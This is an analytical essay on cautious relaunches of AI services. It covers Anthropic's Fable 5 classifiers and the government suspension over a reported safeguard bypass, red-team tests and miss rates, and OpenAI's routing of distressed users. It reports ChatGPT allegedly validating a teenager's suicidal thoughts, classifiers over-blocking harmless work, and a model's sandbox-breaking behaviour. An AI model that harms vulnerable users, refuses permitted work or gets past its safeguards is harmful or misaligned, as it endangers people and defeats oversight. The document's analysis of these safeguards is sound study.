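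Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for danger, and a correct score above 0.8 means the request is harmful. If the classifier blocks only scores above 0.8, a harmful request mistakenly scored at 0.75 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds a margin that stops this request, but it also blocks all the harmless ones scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

The margin also limits what people can gain by disguising a request. If a disguise lowers the score by 0.2, a request that should score 0.9 scores 0.7 and gets past a boundary of 0.8. With the boundary at 0.5, the same disguise helps only requests that should score below 0.7, which are harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any of its earlier launches.

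### Suspension and return

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, Kahn (2026) reported. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

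The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It feared that hostile actors could do the same and misuse the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that Anthropic disagreed with how the government handled the matter.

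Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws Fable 5 had found for the researchers. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work. The comparison is sensible, because a bypass does little harm if it yields only what people can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had an interest in the result because it was trying to restore a suspended product.

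The government also worried that if researchers could find this minor bypass so soon, others might find a serious one. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress during a brief period of testing towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a complete universal bypass by 30 June.

Fortune (2026) reported that the government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 after working with Anthropic on the risks. From 26 June, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it.

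The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened it to users worldwide the next day. For the first week, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but Anthropic had no equivalent of the hypothetical city's 5% stage.

No one published the criteria for bringing Fable back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which gives other developers no standard to meet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described the process as an almost completely ad hoc licensing regime with opaque rules.

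Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to discover and to turn into an attack. Governments and companies could use the scale to control access to a model if they agreed beforehand which rating justifies suspending it and what must happen before it returns.

### The stricter classifier

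Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with an additional classifier trained to recognise the reported technique. It claimed that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests were sent to Opus 4.8. This figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier catches harmful requests in general. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the figure was based on.

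Even a 1% failure rate can matter when people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company also looks for patterns of misuse afterward. It added that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. By its own account, it accepted more false alarms to close a gap it considered almost harmless. It also reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier probably did more to get the model back into service than to prevent attacks, although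 few operators would want to leave a known bypass open.

### Fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, spelling out harmless uses such as explaining symptoms or laboratory results. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, they made new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

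Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. The fallback for biology was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Most users would notice the improvement, but the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

Anthropic reported that the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. It also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content, but the announcement doesn't give the rate at which the classifier misses dangerous questions. Without that rate, a drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new version catches as many dangerous questions as the old one. Suppose the old classifier had blocked 1,000 questions, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether those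 150 include all ten dangerous questions or only six.

There is still a good argument for the change. The original classifier blocked nearly everything about biology, so most of the blocked questions were probably harmless. Even a modest improvement could allow many of them without allowing dangerous ones. Similarly, a city that reopens its chatbot but sends every housing question to clerks could let the chatbot explain where to find a tenancy form.

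### Fable 5.1 and the wider rules

Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reduced false positives on cybersecurity by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) instead reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session for some users. The two measures aren't equivalent, because interventions may include correct ones as well as false positives.

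Anthropic was under commercial pressure to make such a change. Joseph Perla, who founded a firm that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Part of the gain came from permitting more tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which documents its tests of the new model, Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers more often work from those. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of this wider rule from that of a better classifier.

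The tests give some support to the new rule. In one that used open-source software, the underlying model made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, against 79.4% for Opus 5, which the public could already use to search source code. The models differed far more in exploiting flaws, with the underlying model reaching the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four. Permitting the search while still blocking the exploit is therefore reasonable, although attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

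The rule also appears to allow much of the searching for flaws that the July classifier was built to stop. If so, Anthropic loosened some of the safeguards it had tightened two months earlier, which fits its view that the reported bypass was never serious.

Anthropic kept a wide margin for the rest because Fable 5.1 was more capable. It reported that the new safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

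### Did Anthropic publish its missed cases?

In its accounts of these changes, Anthropic published test results but not the rate of missed cases in live traffic. The system card charts the share of harmful test examples that each model's safeguards flagged (their sensitivity). Fable 5.1's safeguards reached the top of the scale, which is useful evidence that the classifiers recognise the kinds of request they were designed for. But when safeguards flag every example, the test can't show whether they are slightly weaker than before. If the test had 300 examples and the classifiers flagged them all, the true miss rate on similar requests could still be 1%.

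In another test, the company used real requests to find vulnerabilities, but it took them from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. These probes are small programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of a subject. Any request the probes missed could not enter the sample, which is the selective labels problem again.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried to break the safeguards with an automated attacker. The attacker sought information on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. It got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the others. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on them could still be as high as 3%, and a different attacker might do better.

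To estimate the live rate, Anthropic would need to audit a random sample of the requests that its classifiers let through. It could draw the sample from Fable 5's traffic, which it keeps for 30 days for safety purposes. Dangerous requests are probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large, and the auditor might also miss a well-disguised one. Anthropic could still publish an upper limit on the rate, as Meta does for rare violations, without showing attackers how to get past the classifiers.

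The loosening has continued since. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as before, but the drop in blocked requests alone can't establish that.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT after lawsuits and reports that it had harmed vulnerable people. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed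 him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger and usually responded with more text from the chatbot.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A week later it announced that it would route sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

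Tests of the router in late September annoyed users who preferred GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner. Some noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages and objected that OpenAI was treating them like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But users would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch. Anthropic handles this better by notifying users at each fallback.

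In early October, OpenAI began sending many of these messages to an updated version of its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, which it judged now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. On 14 October, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, but had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a more humanlike personality within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December.

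Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI wasn't loosening its mental health policies. The changes he had promised concerned tone and adult content, but these are hard to separate from mental health, because a lonely user may come to depend on a warm, attentive personality.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, 13 days after Altman's announcement. It had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors, who wrote ideal answers, helped define good and bad responses, and rated the models' responses. The company reported that inadequate responses had fallen by 65–80%.

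| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in inadequate responses in live use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Difficult test conversations handled as intended, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

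The headline range comes from the first row. OpenAI estimated how often responses in live use fell short of its own written standards before and after the update, but gave only the relative fall, not the rates. If 10% of responses had been inadequate before the update, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, and if 1% had been, it would leave 0.35%. OpenAI also warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal.

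The clinicians found a smaller improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the updated model with GPT-4o, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from live use. They agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, which suggests the right answer is often uncertain even to professionals. Automated graders scored the difficult test conversations and found larger gains, but a model can learn to satisfy written standards without improving as much at helping people.

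The figures support the claim that the updated model gave better answers, but they don't measure what happened to users afterwards. A person may receive a kind, accurate response with a helpline number and never call it. The figures therefore can't show that OpenAI had "mitigated" the danger to users in the way Altman's announcement implied.

Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, made a related objection in the New York Times on 28 October. He argued that the company should prove the problems were under control rather than expect the public to take its word for it. OpenAI had just released numbers, but it had chosen the definitions, the test conversations and the point of comparison. Publishing the same measurements regularly would let outsiders see whether later changes had undone the gains.

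OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's personality in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which had a warmer default tone and more styles for users to choose from. In December the company moved the launch of erotica to the first quarter of 2026 so that it could improve its system for estimating users' ages, and in March it postponed the launch again. The first delay was sensible, because age estimation is the safeguard that would keep minors out. But OpenAI had announced a date before it could show that the safeguard was ready.

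### Fallback compared with a person

The speed and capacity of fallback matter most to a very large service. If a classifier triggers in 5% of a million sessions, it produces 50,000 fallbacks. If each took eight minutes to review, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or a ten-hour day for about 670 people. Staff would spend most of that time on harmless requests.

Fallback also means that a false alarm does little harm, which helps to explain how Anthropic could launch with such a wide margin. The city's threshold was 0.99 because a clerk's review cost $6 and a wrong answer cost $600. If a fallback makes the answer worth only six cents less to the user, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.9999, and it makes sense to hand over almost anything doubtful.

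That calculation assumes that the second model removes the danger. The assumption is plausible for Anthropic, because a less capable model can't help an attacker as much, even when it answers in full. It is weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's updated model still fell short in 9% of the difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a suicidal user may need something that no model can provide.

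No one judges the individual case in either kind of fallback. Anthropic acknowledges that the same high-risk request can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who makes it and with what authority. A member of staff could call a hospital to confirm that it hired someone to test its network, which a classifier can't do, but checking every request this way would be far too slow.

As a compromise, Anthropic lets security professionals and biologists apply for programmes that give them models with looser safeguards. Judging one application takes far less work than judging thousands of requests. But a vetted user can still misuse the model, and someone with one legitimate question may not find it worth applying.

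Providing human help to ChatGPT users at risk of suicide would be expensive but conceivable. In October 2025, Altman said about 800 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Spending eight minutes on each person would take 160,000 hours a week, or 4,000 full-time staff. Eight minutes is very little for someone in crisis, and an hour each would require 30,000 staff, before counting false alarms.

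OpenAI has since given people a much narrower role, reviewing cases before it sends a Trusted Contact alert. People can still make the wrong decision, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows, but they can weigh the circumstances and act outside the chat.

The hypothetical city could use both methods. If a resident tries to get the chatbot to write malicious code, the city can send the request to a more restricted model, since no clerk needs to read it. The city should still refer the tenant whose locks will be changed on Friday to a housing officer.

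## Does a cautious return restore trust?

A tenant who reaches a housing officer gets help even if he never trusts the chatbot again. But a chatbot is of little use if residents avoid it, and dangerous if they believe everything it tells them. An operator that wants to restore trust has to decide which kind it means: stated trust (what people say when asked), repeat use (whether they come back), or appropriate reliance (whether they act on the chatbot's correct answers and doubt its wrong ones).

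Suppose the hypothetical city's chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. If residents act on all 100, the chatbot looks popular, but ten people follow bad advice. If they act on only 80 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, it looks less popular, and ten people look up answers that were already correct, but eight avoid a mistake. For questions about housing law, avoiding those mistakes is well worth the extra checking.

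A relaunch should therefore aim at appropriate reliance, which is also the hardest of the three to measure. The city could measure it by phoning residents. Staff already have to warn residents whose answers the audit sample shows to be wrong, and they can ask on the same call whether the resident had acted on the answer. They can then ask some residents who received right answers the same question, and compare how often each group acted on what it was told.

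### What customers say and what they do

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Gartner's announcement only paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether people were remembering a bad experience or imagining one, and whether they had in mind the same company's chatbot or any chatbot. They might also have answered differently if they had heard that the operator had fixed the fault.

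The survey also suggests that people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Almost half (49%) said they would have been happy to use a chatbot "if the company had provided one", but just 7% had dealt with a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they contacted customer service. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the gap to bad past experiences. That may explain some of it, but the wording suggests that the rest is because many companies didn't offer a chatbot. Customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, so they weren't avoiding AI altogether.

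An earlier Gartner survey (2023) produced a similar number from a different group. Of 497 customers, 8% had used a chatbot in their latest service interaction, and a quarter of those said they would use it again. That is about ten people out of 40, and some of the 40 may have had a good experience. The two surveys can't show whether customers have become more or less forgiving.

If former users do stay away, the relaunch will take longer. The city expects 500 conversations a day when it admits one resident in twenty. If only 27% of that traffic came back, it would have 135 a day and would need 111 days instead of 30 to reach the 15,000 conversations required to pass its gate. The people who return may also be more forgiving, or may never have noticed a mistake, so their satisfaction could make the chatbot look better than it is.

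### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) studied this reluctance before chatbots could write fluent answers. People chose between a statistical forecast and a human forecaster. After seeing both make the same mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human. They were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after watching it perform, even when it had beaten the human.

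Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can be true. Massey and Simmons explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* that people are willing enough to use an algorithm until they gain experience with it and see its errors. A new chatbot may benefit from that goodwill, but one that returns after a publicised incident has probably lost it.

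The same three researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, where people doing paid forecasting tasks were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with 280 people, who predicted how many bikes a scheme would rent out in a given hour and earned up to £5 for accuracy. The participants knew that the model's forecasts were wrong by 80 bikes on average. When they could shift each forecast by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them.

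Explaining the model had much less effect. Of the participants who saw charts of how it used the weather and the time of day, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Letting people adjust the forecasts also improved their results, mainly because more of them used the model. Their average error was 128 bikes when they couldn't adjust the forecasts, 110 when they could adjust them a little and 100 when they could change them freely. But the model alone was off by only about 80, and just 68 of the 280 participants did better than the model.

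It isn't obvious how to give a chatbot's users similar control. A landlord shouldn't be able to adjust the chatbot's answer about the law on housing vouchers, even slightly, but he could reasonably correct the facts it assumed about his case, open the page it relied on, or ask for a person at any time. The bike experiment gives some reason to expect that these options would bring people back, although its participants had only read about the model's errors and hadn't been harmed by one.

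More recent work uses generative AI and small sums of real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with money from an allowance the researchers gave them. Those who got to use it earned $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

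By comparison, someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and didn't mind risk, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Success also depended on the instructions people wrote, so lower bids made some sense. But from the most to the least reliable version, the tool's value fell by 20 cents and the bids by only six, and people undervalued the most reliable version by the widest margin. If users respond as weakly when a chatbot improves, a city could cut its errors from five in ten to one in ten and see only slightly more reliance on it.

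Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. In practice, participants' bids hardly differed ($0.23 and $0.25), but their stated trust, measured by how useful they expected AI to be, fell slightly more after failures on easy diagrams.

### Corrections, apologies and promises

Who corrects a chatbot's error seems to affect how much people trust the chatbot afterwards. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that slipped in a false claim about food or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew, a web page or a second "expert" chatbot. All three corrections worked about equally well on people's beliefs, but participants corrected by Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of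 7, against 4.79 for those corrected by the expert chatbot and 4.76 for those corrected by the web page. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. These effects are medium-sized, about 0.6 of a standard deviation.

The conversation was live rather than imagined, but a false claim about spinach is much less serious than a mistake that could lose someone their home. Sen and Lee also had no group in which the claim went uncorrected, so they can't tell whether Drew's correction repaired its reputation or whether the outside corrections damaged it. One scripted correction is no evidence that Drew would catch its next mistake, so the higher ratings may not have been deserved.

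After a public incident, a chatbot usually can't be the first to correct its mistake, because a newspaper has already done so. The finding is more useful for later mistakes. If the city's staff find a wrong answer in the audit sample, they can post the correction in the original chat as well as phoning the resident.

The evidence for apologising is weaker. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, sympathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. People broadly preferred the explanatory ones but agreed less about which apology suited an invented answer. The study had no group without an apology, so an operator can't tell from it whether apologising is better than just fixing the error.

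According to the review of earlier work in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), experiments with robots suggest that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that offered a simpler repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites tests in which none of these strategies restored trust to its earlier level, but notes that the robots kept failing and may have left people no time to recover. By contrast, Sen and Lee cite research in which visible improvement in a robot raised trust above its starting level.

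The lesson about promises probably applies to chatbots too, although they differ from robots in a laboratory. The city controls the rota, so it can promise that a housing officer will answer every eviction question during opening hours, but it can't honestly promise that the chatbot will never again be wrong about vouchers.

Offering a human agent helps with part of the damage from a chatbot's false answers. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 236 and 364 people, in which a scripted shop chatbot gave false product information in an invented shopping scenario. False answers caused less frustration when a human agent stepped in, but the agent made no significant difference to people's discomfort at finding that a source they had trusted was wrong.

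That discomfort may be a healthy reaction, although Chen and colleagues treat it as a problem the agent failed to solve. A clerk who corrects the chatbot's answer about vouchers solves the landlord's problem but gives him no reason to believe the chatbot's next answer, so he would be wise to stay suspicious.

A friendly manner can help a chatbot keep users' trust when its advice fails. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, gave 132 students 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and let them decide how many to invest on a chatbot's advice. A researcher secretly played the chatbot, either as an equal who called the student "friend" or as a servant who said "master". The researchers fixed the results so that every student lost coins in the fourth and sixth rounds. Students with the friendly version invested more coins on its advice, and their investments stayed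 relatively stable through the losses.

Mou and colleagues describe friendship as a buffer that helps trust recover, but the friendly chatbot's losses came in the same rounds as the servant's, so its performance did not justify the extra coins. An operator that relaunched a chatbot with a warmer personality but the same error rate might see repeat use rise and appropriate reliance fall.

### Does caution reassure people or put them off?

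A phased relaunch makes a chatbot visibly more cautious. Users may find its answers more believable because it tells them when it can't answer, or they may learn that it usually can't help and stop asking.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals, with and without reasons, on 599 American adults. Each person read a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The chatbot refused to answer none, two or four of the questions. Some of the people who saw refusals were also given a reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information it found conflicted. The researchers wrote the responses in advance with AI models and, leaving aside the refusals, made half of them false.

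Refusing some questions did not make the chatbot's remaining answers seem more accurate to participants than those of a chatbot that always answered. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers ranked in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than true ones.

The study's design makes it a hard test of the idea that caution restores trust. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the chatbot that refused was no more reliable when it did answer, and participants were right not to think it was. A real threshold, if it works, makes the remaining answers more accurate than before. Users might notice that improvement over several weeks, but this study had no such improvement to notice.

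There is only limited evidence that refusals discourage people from using a chatbot. Although people disliked each refusal, their overall rating of the chatbot didn't differ significantly between groups, even with four refusals in 18. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A rating after one session doesn't show whether someone would have come back the following week.

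One group, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, rated the chatbot that never refused to answer 0.41 points higher overall than the cautious ones. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users most likely to complain about caution may therefore be among those who need it most, and an operator that loosened its threshold to please them would expose them to more errors.

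At the strict setting, the city's chatbot hands over about 21% of conversations, close to the 22% refusal rate in the experiment's frequent group. At the middle setting, it hands over about 6%. A resident who asks five unrelated questions has a 69% chance of at least one handover at the strict setting and a 26% chance at the middle one. The experiment suggests that adding a reason to the handover message will help more once the city moves to the middle setting.

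*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which compared ways of declining a request, also found that people rated a refusal with an explanation below full compliance but above a blunt no. But a handover, unlike a refusal, should end with an answer from a clerk, and neither study included a handover to a person. They are therefore better evidence about New York's chatbot, which left users without an answer, than about a service backed by clerks.

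Whether a handover feels better than a refusal presumably depends on how long it takes and whether the resident has to start again, but none of the experiments described here varied either factor. The survey evidence is only suggestive. When Gartner (2026) asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person if needed. The firm also warned that people who must first go through several failed AI attempts are less likely to use the tool again. The consumer survey that California's legislators considered suggests that most people lose patience within minutes.

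The city could learn more by recording, for each handover, how long the resident waited, whether they had to repeat their story and whether they used the chatbot again within three months. Waits depend partly on luck, so comparing residents who wrote at the same hour on different days, some with short waits and some with long ones, would be fairly informative. Some people won't return because they have no more questions, but that should affect both groups about equally.

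### Trust among staff

Clerks are likely to notice first if the chatbot has improved, because they see hundreds of conversations while residents see only their own. Clerks can also undermine a relaunch without anyone noticing. A clerk who distrusts the chatbot will tell callers to ignore it and rewrite its drafts from scratch, while one who trusts it too much will pass on its mistakes.

Forcing people to use a chatbot can be very unpopular, as IBM found with AskHR, an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions about benefits and other personnel matters. According to *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong* (Burleigh, 2024), IBM introduced AskHR in 2017 and "nobody used it", in the words of its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux. In 2018, IBM told more than 20,000 workers that they had to use it instead of asking the HR department.

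| | Score for IBM's HR department | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot became compulsory | +19 | Satisfaction, from 0 to 100 |
| Within a year of the change | −35 | Net promoter score, from −100 to 100 |
| 2024 | In the +80s | Satisfaction, from 0 to 100 |

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who would recommend a service minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it. Satisfaction scores use a different scale, so the change from +19 to −35 can't be read as a 54-point fall. The first and last scores appear to use the same scale, and the rise between them is large.

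LaMoreaux explains that IBM had treated the chatbot as a technical change and designed it from the HR team's point of view. The company then asked managers what they liked and what could be better. They liked immediate answers that fitted their circumstances, so IBM made the answers shorter and more personal and added help with job transfers and practice for difficult conversations. People still handle sensitive matters such as misconduct and poor performance. LaMoreaux recommends asking workers to automate their tasks gradually.

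IBM's account of AskHR is believable, but it comes from the executive responsible, and IBM changed many things over the six years. The satisfaction scores also cover a whole department, not just AskHR. The company says AskHR now handles 94% of employees' queries, but repeat use is evidence of trust only when people have a real alternative. IBM made AskHR compulsory, and it says the system cut the HR operating budget by 40%, so there may be fewer HR staff to ask instead.

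IBM's figures come from employees with questions, not from the HR staff who worked alongside the chatbot. The city would need to ask its clerks separately. An anonymous question about each subject, such as "Would you tell a caller to use the chatbot for this?", would probably reveal more than a general rating, since a clerk may trust the chatbot on recycling but not on deposits.

The rate at which clerks accept drafts is easy to collect but can be misleading. If 90 of 100 drafts are right, one clerk might accept all 100, while another might accept 85 right ones and two wrong ones. The second clerk has a lower acceptance rate but sends out eight fewer errors. The city should therefore count how many wrong drafts clerks catch among the old cases it mixes into their queue.

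Managers should ask clerks why they use workarounds before forbidding them. If clerks keep copying residents' questions into the city's ordinary search page, the chatbot may be slow, or it may be wrong about something that only the clerks have noticed. Any clerk should also be able to send all questions on a subject to staff for the rest of the day, with a duty manager reviewing the decision afterwards. Staff who can only file a report and then watch the chatbot repeat the mistake have little reason to trust the chatbot or their managers.

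### What to disclose at relaunch

tianpan.co's *The Overcorrection Trap*, an opinion article for people who build AI products, argues that removing a feature after a failure makes recovery slower. It advises operators to explain why the error happened, state what the system still can't do reliably and publish a log of changes in plain language. The advice on disclosure is sensible. The claim about slower recovery is much weaker, because the article doesn't tie it to any particular study, and an operator that leaves a harmful chatbot running to protect its reputation has its priorities wrong.

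Suppose the city traced the voucher mistake to a missing page on its website, and is about to widen access from 5% to 25%. Its notice could read:

> This chatbot wrongly told some landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The law does not allow this. If you acted on that answer, please call the housing desk. We have added the missing page and now check answers against it. Staff have since read 15,000 conversations and found no serious errors, but we cannot rule out serious errors in as many as one in 5,000 conversations. Housing officers answer all questions about eviction, from 8 am to 6 pm. You can ask for a person at any time. Staff may read what you write.

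The city should also send the correction directly to every landlord it can identify who received the wrong answer. They believed the chatbot, so they are the least likely to read a notice about it. On a separate page, the city can publish its gate, its definition of a serious error, the results of each stage and any rollbacks. If it publishes the gate before the results, outsiders can check that it didn't lower the standard to fit the results.

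Even a candid notice can't prove that the chatbot is safe. It describes the fault the city found, but a similar one about deposits may remain undiscovered. Readers also have to trust the city's account of the 15,000 conversations, unless it lets an independent auditor reread a random selection of them with residents' names removed.

An explanation also doesn't have to be true to be convincing. Nahar and colleagues assigned reasons to the chatbot's refusals as part of their experiment, so the reasons were unrelated to what the chatbot had found. People were still noticeably happier with an occasional refusal when it came with a reason.
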